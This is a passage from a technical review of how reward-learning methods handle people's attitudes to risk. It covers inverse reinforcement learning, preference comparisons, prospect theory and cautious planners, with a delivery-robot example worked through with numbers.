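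Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, tested an extended version with ten people in a driving simulator. Participants had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car had a 30% chance each of doing nothing, speeding up or slowing down, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. Participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. The program learned from one minute of each person's driving and predicted another minute.

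The new model had smaller errors than a risk-neutral model in predicting the distance between the cars for all ten people. The reductions ranged from 3% to 22% and averaged 11%. The largest was for someone who stayed about six car lengths back. When this driver got close to the leading car, the new model correctly predicted braking, while the risk-neutral model often predicted that the gap would shrink further. The smallest was for a driver who followed at about three car lengths and seemed to be risk-neutral.

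For the most cautious driver, both models inferred similar cost weights, so the new model's better predictions came from accounting for the driver's attitude to risk. For another driver, the risk-neutral model put a weight of 0.23 on falling too far behind, while the new model put it at 0.64. Assuming risk neutrality may make a driver who hangs back appear not to mind much about being far behind. Nobody knows this driver's true weights, but the difference shows how much the assumption can affect the learned reward.

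These predictions concern new driving, so they are stronger evidence than a fit to old answers, but they don't rule out expected utility. The program inferred that the most cautious driver put the chance of the leader slowing down at between 50% and 85%, when the true chance was 30%. A driver who had got the wrong impression from two minutes of driving could behave the same way while minimising expected cost. Singh and colleagues distinguish expected cost from expected utility in their introduction, but compared their model only with expected cost.

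### Prospect theory in sequences of decisions

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) inferred a prospect-theory value function from sequences of decisions. It built on *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013), which found that a risk-sensitive learning rule fitted people's choices significantly better than the standard one.

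The standard rule, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of how good each action is in each state. After every step it moves the estimate in proportion to the surprise, which is how much better or worse things went than expected. The risk-sensitive rule first passes the surprise through a value function v:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\, v\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

where η is the step size and γ is the discount factor again. Suppose v doubles bad surprises and leaves good ones alone. The estimate for the square then settles where 0.98 × (10 − Q) equals 2 × 0.02 × (Q + 100), which is at 5.7 instead of 7.8. The delivery robot would take the empty street.

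Ratliff and Mazumdar tried to recover v from behaviour in a grid world and in a model of passengers deciding whether to accept a ride at the current price or wait. The prices and travel times were real data from Washington, D.C., but the passengers were simulated. The learned policies closely matched the true ones. This shows that the method can recover an agent's attitude to risk if that attitude is of the assumed kind, but not whether people's attitudes are of that kind.

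Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) used data from real drivers in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*. A driver merging at a roundabout can yield, which always works, or go ahead and hope that the other car gives way. The researchers first learned a utility function from driving that involved no such decision. They then held it fixed and used the merging decisions to estimate two CPT parameters, one for the curvature of the value function and one for the distortion of probabilities. This order keeps a driver's caution from biasing the estimate of what they want, provided that they want the same things in both situations.

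The program had to estimate the probability that drivers assigned to the other car giving way. It used a logistic function of the difference between the two cars' arrival times, so any error in that function could look like a distortion of probability.

The CPT model predicted decisions better than a rule based on arrival times, and about as well as a neural network that needed much more data. Sun and colleagues did not compare it with an expected-utility model. They could have obtained one from their formulas by fixing the probability parameter at 1 and leaving the curve free. The comparison would have shown whether distorted probabilities improved the predictions.

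## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about a reward, 2021 to 2026

Most preference-learning programs learn from comparisons of finished runs, then plan actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Since 2021, several groups have worked out which reward functions such comparisons can distinguish, usually assuming that people give unlimited answers and behave exactly as the program's model predicts. Even under these assumptions, the answers do not always determine what a robot should do when it faces a risk.

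### The same ranking, opposite advice

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a small example. A robot can play safe, for a reward of 0, or gamble. The gamble has a 50% chance of a loss, worth −10, and a 50% chance of a win. Compare two reward functions that differ only in the value of the win:

| Value of the win | Ranking of outcomes | Average reward from gambling | Best action |
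|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Win, safe, loss | 0.5 | Gamble |
| 9 | Win, safe, loss | −0.5 | Play safe |

Someone who never makes mistakes gives the same answers under both reward functions, so a program can't determine from any number of comparisons whether the robot should gamble. Comparisons of known outcomes give only an ordinal utility, as with the delivery customer's ranking of the three runs, and choosing between gambles requires a cardinal one.

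### What each kind of answer determines

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove how much of the reward would remain undetermined even with unlimited answers. When the answers are noisy, they assume that people follow the logistic choice model with a known β.

| What people compare | What the answers leave open |
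|---|---|
| Segments, with logistic noise | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Complete runs, with logistic noise | Potential shaping, and the rewards for steps the robot can never reach |
| Segments, without mistakes | At least the overall scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero |
| Complete runs, without mistakes | At least potential shaping, the overall scale and the rewards for unreachable steps |
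| Lotteries over complete runs, without mistakes | Potential shaping, the overall scale and the rewards for unreachable steps |

*Potential shaping* shifts reward between steps of a run. For example, a designer could give the delivery robot 5 points for entering the square and take them back when it leaves. The ranking of complete runs and the best policy stay the same, so this ambiguity doesn't affect planning. Neither does the reward's overall scale. Comparisons of lotteries, or comparisons with logistic noise, therefore determine everything needed for planning in that environment.

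Comparisons made without mistakes may not reveal the relative sizes of rewards. How much they reveal depends on whether the environment lets the robot combine steps, so that people can rank sums of rewards. If someone prefers one large reward to two small ones but prefers three small ones to the large one, the large one must be worth between two and three small ones. Where the robot can't combine steps in this way, as in the gambling example, the comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards.

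A program can learn more from people who make mistakes than from people who don't. Skalse and colleagues explain that under the logistic model, how often people make mistakes shows how far apart two values are.

### Measuring preferences by mistakes

Rearranging the logistic formula gives the gap between two values:

$$V(A) - V(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)}$$

In the gambling example, suppose people answer with β = 0.1. They choose the safe outcome over the win 25% of the time if the win is worth 11, and 29% of the time if it is worth 9. In both cases they choose the loss over the safe outcome 27% of the time. So the robot should gamble if people make fewer mistakes about the win than about the loss. If the win is worth 11, the difference between the two mistake rates would reach twice its standard error after about 4,000 answers to each question.

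Larger gaps are impossible to measure this way. With β = 1, the probability that the delivery customer chooses the run with the collision over the punctual one is about 10⁻⁴⁶ if the collision is worth −100, and about 10⁻⁹⁰ if it is worth −200. No customer will ever make either mistake, so their choices cannot show which value is right, even though the robot's best route depends on it.

A program that assumes a linear reward can avoid this problem by asking about closer alternatives, such as a collision and a very long delay. If the customer is indifferent between a collision and arriving 107 minutes late, the program can calculate a penalty for the collision. But the size of that penalty depends on the assumption that every minute of delay matters equally.

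The result also depends on the form of the noise. Suppose people pick the better option 76% of the time for one pair and 99.9% of the time for another. The logistic formula implies that the gap in reward is six times as large for the second pair, while Thurstone's bell-curve model implies that it is only 4.4 times as large. If people made mistakes at a fixed rate whatever the gap, their answers would reveal only the ranking. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy answers rely heavily on the logistic form, and that answers with many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of the gaps.

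Even with a correct noise model, the measured gaps in utility might not be the ones that determine choices between gambles. Most participants in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment preferred a certain 3,000 pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. If they maximise expected utility, the step from 3,000 to 4,000 adds less than a quarter as much utility as the step from nothing to 3,000. But almost everyone would take a certain 4,000 over a certain 3,000, and a certain 3,000 over nothing. A program that inferred utility gaps from how often people make mistakes would therefore find two very large gaps and could estimate their ratio only roughly.

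People make few mistakes when a difference is easy to see, even if it hardly matters to them. With a clock on the screen, a customer could always pick out the run that finished one second earlier, but they might often misjudge which of two robots passed closer to a pedestrian, even if they cared a lot about it. In the pilot study by Basu, Singhal and Dragan, β was 3.5 times as high when people also said which feature mattered most, so a program that used the same β throughout would infer reward gaps 3.5 times as large from those questions.

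The two scales could still agree for some people and some tasks. Researchers could test this by estimating utilities from a person's mistakes when comparing known outcomes, then using those utilities to predict the same person's choices between gambles.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

Knox and colleagues' alternative is to model people as judging how well the robot chose. A segment's *regret* is the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones available:

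$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\bigr]$$

Here V\*(s) is the best expected total reward from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of choosing a segment is a logistic function of the difference in regret between the two segments, and the one with lower regret is more likely to be chosen.

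Suppose a robot is ten steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But after the first clip the robot can still reach the goal with a total return of −10, while after the second the best possible total is −14. The clips' regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and with β = 1 the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

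Under the regret model, comparisons can distinguish the two reward functions in the gambling example. If the win is worth 11, gambling has no regret and playing safe has a regret of 0.5, so people tend to prefer a clip of the gamble even if it ends in a loss. If the win is worth 9, they tend to prefer the safe clip. People are now comparing lotteries, because they judge each action by everything that could have followed from it.

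Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind determine the optimal policies:

1. An optimal segment has a regret of zero, and any other segment has a positive regret.
2. The answers therefore put all the optimal segments, and no others, in joint first place.
3. Any reward function that fits all the answers must put the same segments first.
4. Those segments show which actions are optimal in each state, so the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one.

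The proof works with or without mistakes, so it doesn't rely on reading preferences from error rates.

They also show that partial return can fail even without risk. If two segments have the same length, adding 2 to the reward for every step does not change the difference between their partial returns. But it turns a reward of −1 per step into a reward of +1, and the robot would then do best by never reaching its goal. Skalse and colleagues avoid this ambiguity only because they allow comparisons between segments of different lengths, including a single step against no step.

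The regret model has two drawbacks when outcomes are uncertain. First, it assumes that people judge a gamble by its average reward. If a cautious customer prefers the empty street, the program will infer a harsher penalty for collisions, just as a risk-neutral program does with ordinary lotteries. Second, it ranks clips by how good the robot's decision was, even when the outcome was bad. For the risk-neutral delivery customer, crossing the square has a regret of 0 and taking the empty street has a regret of 0.8. With β = 1, the model predicts that this customer will choose a clip of the robot hitting a pedestrian in the square over a clip of a punctual delivery by the empty street 69% of the time.

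Second, the learned reward can be badly wrong once the probabilities of outcomes change. Skalse and colleagues prove this for answers that reveal only the average reward of each action. Their result applies to answers based on regret, because regret depends on those averages. At a 2% risk of collision, the square is worth 7.8 if an early delivery is worth 10 and a collision −100. It is also worth 7.8 if they are worth 8 and −2, so judgements of this decision can't distinguish the two reward functions. If the risk rises to 5%, the square is worth 4.5 under the first and 7.5 under the second. The empty street is worth 7, so it is the better route under the first reward function but not the second.

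### Fifty people and a delivery van

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs for fuel and roadblocks. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

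The regret model predicted the answers better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers participants actually gave. The improvement is small, and most of the variation in people's answers remains unexplained.

With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model learned a reward that led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model did. With about 180 or more, both always learned such a reward, although the regret model's average score was usually still higher. The researchers had collected some of the questions specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

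The van always went where the player sent it, so the study doesn't show whether people judge risky decisions by their quality or by how they turned out. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how the question is put. When chance affects outcomes, a person might give credit for good luck as well as good decisions. To represent this, the researchers suggest adding the partial return to the change in the best achievable future reward. This sum, the *change in expected return*, equals regret with the sign reversed when chance plays no part.

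### What people expect to happen next

The regret model assumes that people know how each situation would best continue. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, let people be wrong about this. In their model, a person scores a segment by its *bootstrapped return*:

$$r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}) + V(s_T)$$

where V(s_T) is how much reward the person expects after the segment ends, whether or not they are right.

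Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot taking one step to the left edge of a grid, and another shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. If the person wrongly thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, they may prefer the first clip. A program that uses the regret model and is given the real layout will infer that the person likes the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's program learns r and V separately, so it can attribute the choice to the person's expectations. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and the choice depends only on r.

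The paper proves that this separation works under two conditions. The person must rank lotteries over endless runs by expected total reward, and must compare segments as if imagining each one continuing in the same way, with the starting point having no lasting effect. Then, for any r and V that fit all the person's comparisons, the reward r ranks the lotteries correctly.

In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, the program recovered the same reward from two simulated people with different ideas about the walls. But it needed about 15,000 answers from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At three to five seconds per answer, that would take a real person 12 to 21 hours. Comparing segments that ended in the same state made learning faster.

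Marklund and Van Roy also argue that people don't need to compare lotteries, because comparing long runs of outcomes can provide the same information. A customer could compare 100 slow deliveries, worth 700 points in total, with 98 early deliveries and two collisions, worth 780 if each collision is worth −100 but 580 if each is worth −200. The customer's choice shows which of the two collision values fits their preferences better.

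This works only if the customer values a gamble at its average total reward, as the first condition requires. A cautious customer, for whom each extra point adds less utility than the last, will also prefer 780 points to 700. The program will correctly learn that a collision is worth −100 but not that the customer dislikes risk, so it will still send the robot through the square on a single trip.

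People's expectations can also depend on how competent they think the robot is. A fast road along a cliff is a good choice for an expert driver but a terrible one for a clumsy robot. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether this belief affects people's answers. One group watched a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third saw neither.

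All three groups, each with 46 people, then compared pairs of clips, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

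The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the difference is unlikely to reflect different tastes. A program that attributes every answer to the reward would still infer that one group values caution more. It could make the same mistake about a delivery customer who simply doubts that the robot can get through a crowd.

### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study people who have to act before they know the facts. If a perfectly accurate test shows that a traveller doesn't have a dangerous disease, nobody would quarantine them, so the decision reveals nothing about how people weigh freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms but no test result, people may disagree, and their decisions reveal how likely the disease must be before they would choose quarantine.

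In the simplest version, a person decides whether to take a precaution. Let c be the loss from an unnecessary precaution and 1 − c the loss from failing to take a necessary one, scaled to add up to 1. Someone who minimises expected loss takes the precaution whenever the probability that it is needed is at least c. A program can learn c by observing the probability at which the person starts taking the precaution, even if the person makes no mistakes.

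For the delivery customer, the precaution is taking the empty street, and c is the highest collision risk they would accept in the square. That risk is 2.7% if they value a collision at −100, or 1.4% if they value it at −200. How customers rank recordings of finished trips can't show which of these values they hold, but a single decision between the street and the square at a 2% risk can.

To estimate c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

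$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where p_c measures how often the person faces probabilities close to c. Suppose the risk in the square varies evenly between 0% and 5% from day to day. A program could then locate the customer's threshold to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, after 37 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. If the facts are always certain, p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

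The method can also cope with some systematic errors. A doctor in a busy emergency room might use only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the program is told which measurements the doctor uses, it can still find the threshold from a similar number of decisions. If it also has to infer which measurements the doctor uses, it needs further assumptions and more decisions.

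But a threshold alone does not determine a person's utility. Laidlaw and Russell assume that people maximise expected utility, and leave prospect theory to later work. A customer who switches routes at a 1.4% risk may value a collision at −200, or may value it at −100 but treat a 1.4% chance as if it were 2.7%. Both lead to the same decisions, so the program would need to vary the stakes as well as the risk to tell them apart.

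### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit the preference model, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They displayed each segment's partial return or regret, taught people to calculate it, or changed the wording of the question. In most experiments, the control groups were asked "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded question asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage people to judge by partial return, or which path reflected "better decision-making", to encourage them to judge by regret.

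| Method | Target model | People (target / control) | Answers closer to the model? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
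| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Wording, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Wording, in a game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

Displaying the score is impractical outside an experiment because the program would already have to know the reward. Training worked in the original game, but learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game may have tired people out. The people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return.

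In the game with chance, tunnels sent the van to a random exit. Researchers asked people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to count luck as well as good decisions, but the question significantly shifted their answers towards regret. The wording of a question affects people's answers, but researchers can't yet rely on it to produce the ones they want.

The last column is less certain than the others, because the researchers compared learning curves by eye instead of testing the differences. In one case the learned reward improved even though the answers had not moved closer to the model. The participants were also a selected group, because the researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first wording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

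One objection is that this changes the person to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. But they taught every participant the rewards beforehand, so the experiments can't show whether training would leave a person's own values unchanged.

Participants also didn't always agree with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people in the main training experiment rated partial return 4.2 on average and regret 6.3. Training people to use a rule they only partly accept makes their answers more consistent, but the robot may then learn something they don't want.

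The danger is greater when outcomes are uncertain, which they never were in the training experiments. A program could train the cautious delivery customer to judge every route by its average reward. The customer's answers would then fit the model very well, but the robot would cut through the square against the customer's wishes, so good predictions would no longer be evidence that the model describes what the customer wants.

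Influencing people's answers is easier to defend when it helps them say what they mean, for example by rewording a question that doesn't make clear whether it is about the outcome or the decision. Dandekar and colleagues similarly distinguish showing people representative examples of what a robot can do from hiding its failures to get the desired answers.

Researchers could also ask people about both outcomes and decisions, because the two answers together reveal more than either does alone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that people can say winning a lottery is better than losing it, and also that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

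### Pooling answers from several people

Researchers sometimes fit one reward to answers from many people, as Christiano's team did with its contractors. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the usual logistic fit then ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule, if people compare all pairs of options equally often. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another option.

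Suppose a delivery robot can ring the doorbell or leave the parcel quietly. Eight customers in ten gain 1 point from the bell, while the other two have sleeping babies and lose 20. Ringing has an average value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2, but 80% of customers prefer it, so the program learns that the robot should ring.

If people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average-utility ranking in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited answers. To find out that the bell does more harm than good, the program would also need data on who gave each answer or how much the bell matters to them.

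## Learning a reward and an attitude to risk together, 2023 to 2026

A program that assumes people are risk-neutral can explain a cautious choice between gambles only by changing the reward it infers. Several groups have looked for ways to distinguish a person's reward from their attitude to risk, mostly in theory and simulation.

### How caution turns into a false penalty

Suppose the delivery customer follows cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with the median parameters from 1992, and counts any positive reward as a gain. The three runs are still worth 10, 7 and −100. The slow route then has a value of 7^0.88 = 5.5, and the fast route has a value of

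$$0.871 \times 10^{0.88} - 0.0624 \times 2.25 \times 100^{0.88} = 6.6 - 8.1 = -1.5$$

where 0.871 and 0.0624 are the weights that this customer gives to the 98% and 2% chances.

The slow route is ahead by 7.0. With β = 0.2, the customer chooses it 80% of the time, whereas a risk-neutral model with the correct reward predicts 46%. Suppose the program already knows β and the values of the two clean runs, so it can adjust only the cost of a collision, C. Given enough answers, it settles where

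$$0.98 \times 10 - 0.02\,C - 7 = -7.0$$

which gives C = 490 instead of 100. (A program that could adjust the other weights as well would spread the error among them.)

As long as the risk stays at 2%, the program predicts this customer's choices perfectly. But suppose that on market days the risk in the square rises to 10%, and roadworks turn the slow route into a detour that arrives 30 minutes late, for a reward of −23:

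| | Square | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, following CPT | −16.6 | −35.5 | Square |
| A robot that averages, with the learned cost of 490 | −40 | −23 | Detour |
| A robot that averages, with the true cost of 100 | −1 | −23 | Square |

The learned reward also leads to bad decisions when nothing is uncertain. The customer would accept a delay of up to 107 minutes to avoid a collision that would otherwise be certain, but the robot would accept up to 497 minutes.

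The size of the error depends on which gambles the program uses in its questions. The middle column of the table below is for a customer who has CPT's value function but uses the true probabilities, and so still maximises expected utility.

| Risk of collision in the question | Learned value of the collision: curved values only | Learned value of the collision: full CPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −223 | −666 |
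| 2% | −175 | −490 |
| 10% | −137 | −242 |
| 50% | −129 | −118 |

At a 2% risk, the value function alone adds 75 to the estimated cost of a collision, and distorted probabilities alone would add 266. If the estimated cost falls as the risk in the questions rises, the risk-neutral model is probably wrong.

One remedy is to learn the reward without gambles first and then the attitude to risk, as Sun and colleagues did for merging drivers. Another is to estimate everything at once.

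### A test with simulated teachers

Tung and colleagues tried estimating everything at once in a two-dimensional simulation of a robot among pedestrians. The scenes included corridors, junctions, doorways and open spaces, with people walking towards the robot or standing in groups. In each scene the robot could go forward, slow down, stop, turn left or right, or go forward while bearing left or right. The researchers simulated each of these seven actions 50 times and described every result with five features:

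| Feature | True weight |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| How far pedestrians had to deviate | −0.20 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Three simulated teachers compared pairs of actions. The first averaged the reward, the second followed CPT with the 1992 median parameters, and the third followed a stronger version of CPT that multiplied losses by 3 instead of 2.25 and distorted probabilities more. Two programs then learned from each teacher's answers using the logistic choice model. The expected-utility learner estimated only the five reward weights, while the CPT learner estimated the weights and the CPT parameters together.

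The researchers measured *action regret*, the value lost by the teacher's own standard when the robot acts on what it has learned, in scenes kept out of training. The expected-utility learner had the lower regret when the teacher averaged. With either CPT teacher, the CPT learner did much better. Its regret fell steadily as it received more answers, while the expected-utility learner's stayed at a higher level because its model can't represent the teacher's attitude to risk, however much data it gets.

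Tung's team describe these results as preliminary and leave tests with people for later work. They ran each condition with only five random seeds. The CPT learner also had an advantage because it used exactly the kind of model that produced the CPT teachers' answers. Such a match can't be guaranteed with real people.

The expected-utility learner assumed both true probabilities and a linear utility, so its failure doesn't show which assumption caused it. A learner that kept the true probabilities but allowed a curved utility would have helped to separate the effects of the two assumptions, and it might have closed part of the gap.

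Low regret also doesn't prove that the CPT learner found the right reward. If the learner overestimates the collision penalty and underestimates caution, the two errors can partly cancel out, and the robot may still choose well in similar scenes. The researchers suggest that their learner separates the penalty from caution, but comparing the learned weights directly with the true ones would be better evidence.

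The paper gives a weighting function by the economist Drazen Prelec, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), but takes the parameters from Tversky and Kahneman, who estimated them for a different formula. With the loss parameter of 0.69, Prelec's function gives a 2% chance a weight of 7.7%, while Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives it 6.2%. Using Prelec's function in the delivery example would raise the false penalty for a collision from 490 to 570.

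The other complication is that 50 simulations are too few to estimate the risk of rare accidents accurately. The smallest risk above zero that the program can represent is 2%, and an action with a true collision risk of 1% has about a 60% chance of producing no collisions in 50 simulations. This did not affect the test, because the teachers judged the same 50 outcomes as the learners. On a real robot, a weighting function that triples small probabilities would magnify such sampling errors.

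### Learning the person's utility curve

Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call an agent *risk-aligned* if it acts in accordance with its user's attitude to risk. They designed experiments in simple grid worlds to test for this and ran them on the agent from Christiano's team. They point out that preference data may contain no information about risk because of how the questions are built, and that the reinforcement learning algorithm does not explicitly account for risk either. A designer must fix both problems to get a risk-aligned robot.

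Tung's CPT learner places the attitude to risk in the person. So do Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, but they keep expected utility. They assume that a person chooses the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[U\Bigl(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

where r describes the task and the increasing function U is a utility curve like those in the earlier examples. When nothing is uncertain, the method agrees with the usual model.

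A person with a curved utility may choose differently depending on what they have already earned, as in the earlier example with two trips. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step decision problem with monetary rewards. Participants had full information about the problem and gave an answer for each situation and each amount earned so far. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount earned.

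A risk-neutral person would have no reason to do this unless the options were tied. But asking about each amount separately may have encouraged people to vary their answers. Earlier earnings can also matter under CPT, for example if people judge their total against a fixed reference point. The result is therefore not evidence that people use true probabilities rather than distorted ones.

The method takes the reward r as known and learns only U. Even then, behaviour in one environment may leave U largely undetermined. If the delivery customer refuses a 2% risk of a collision, the utility of a collision must be below −140, so −200 and −1,000 both fit. But at a 0.5% risk, a customer who assigns a collision a utility of −200 would choose the square, while one who assigns it −1,000 would choose the empty street. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility curves can fit the same demonstrations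 perfectly but share no best policy once the probabilities or the rewards change.

Demonstrations in several environments narrow the possibilities. The researchers prove that someone's best policies in every possible environment would determine U exactly, though of course nobody can collect them all. Their practical algorithm finds one curve that fits:

1. Start with any increasing curve.
2. Plan the best behaviour for that curve in each environment.
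3. Compare the distribution of total rewards from this behaviour with the distribution from the person's demonstrations.
4. Lower the curve at totals that the planned behaviour reaches too often, raise it at totals that the person reaches more often, and repeat.

The program rounds each reward to a grid to keep the number of possible totals from growing too large. Lazzati and Metelli leave the harder problem of learning the reward and the curve together to future work.

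Any such method depends on good evidence about people's attitudes to risk, and choices between imaginary lotteries may not provide it. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) review ways of measuring these attitudes. They conclude that people's real behaviour is a more valid guide than their hypothetical choices, and that people's reports of their general willingness to take risks are more reliable than their choices between lotteries. This is a difficulty for methods that teach robots through preference queries, because a query about two uncertain routes is a choice between lotteries.

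They also advise against building in any single theory of risk, including CPT, because the best theory seems to differ between people and even for the same person in different situations. One study they cite found that a single factor explained about 60% of the variation in individual attitudes to risk. This is more encouraging than Tversky and Kahneman's conclusion that no general trait exists, but a robot would still have a lot to learn about each task.

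### Making the planner cautious

Zhao and colleagues leave the usual model of people's answers alone and place the attitude to risk in the planner. With their algorithm, *RA-PbRL*, a person compares finished runs, and the probability of each answer depends only on the two total rewards. The planner then maximises an objective such as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes:

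$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_X^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here α is the share of outcomes that counts as the worst, and F_X^{-1}(τ) is the reward at position τ when the outcomes are in order from worst to best. For the delivery robot with α = 5%, the worst trips through the square are the 2% with a collision and another 3% that go well:

$$\frac{0.02 \times (-100) + 0.03 \times 10}{0.05} = -34$$

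The empty street is worth 7 whatever α is, so the robot takes it. It would cross the square only if α were above 73%.

This approach avoids the false penalty because nobody answers questions about gambles. But the designer chooses α, so a cautious customer and a bold one who rank finished runs alike will get the same robot. CVaR also depends on how bad a collision is, not just on its place in the ranking, and comparisons of finished runs measure that poorly.

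The algorithm learns the dynamics and the reward together. After each comparison, it keeps every policy that could still be the best under some plausible combination of dynamics and reward. It then runs the two remaining policies whose risk-adjusted values might differ most, and the person compares the two runs.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for CVaR of the total reward, the algorithm's cumulative shortfall over K rounds grows at most in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This upper bound is also proportional to 1/α, so it is 20 times higher when α is 5% than when the planner uses the plain average. If the planner applies CVaR afresh at every step, the bound depends on how often the robot reaches the rarest states, and the researchers show that some such dependence is unavoidable.

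The researchers tested RA-PbRL with simulated answers, first in a small problem with four states, three actions and six steps, and then on a simulated running robot with 10,000 comparisons. It usually had a smaller shortfall than earlier methods, including a risk-neutral one. They measured the shortfall against the cautious objective itself, so the results show that the algorithm achieves the caution a designer specifies, but not that people want that much caution.

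### Caution about the reward itself

A robot may also be unsure what the person wants, and the standard linear method averages over this uncertainty. In the earlier worked example, the robot picked trajectory B, which was worth 0.2 to the speed-lover, 1.0 to the middle candidate and 1.8 to the distance-lover, over a compromise worth 1.2 to all three. Suppose the robot instead averages over only the worst 20% of its belief. For B, that 20% is made up of 11.2% from the speed-lover and 8.8% from the middle candidate, so B averages only 0.55 and the robot chooses the compromise.

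Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, use the same idea with neural networks and a fixed set of comparisons. In such a set, a trajectory may have won most of its comparisons but taken part in very few. The method treats each comparison as a vote. With a uniform prior belief about how often a trajectory wins, three wins out of four give an estimate of 67% with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, while 75 wins out of 100 give an estimate of 75% with a standard deviation of 4 points.

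The program uses these beliefs to learn a distribution over rewards instead of a single value, then plans with CVaR. In mazes and robot control tasks it did better than the alternatives, especially in the worst cases. It tended to avoid regions with few comparisons.

The caution here comes from the robot's uncertainty about the reward, not from the customer's attitude to gambles. If customers have judged thousands of trips through the square, this source of caution almost disappears, even though the risk of a collision is the same as before. Because the planner considers the whole distribution of total reward, chance in the environment can still make it cautious.

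### Prospect theory in the training loss

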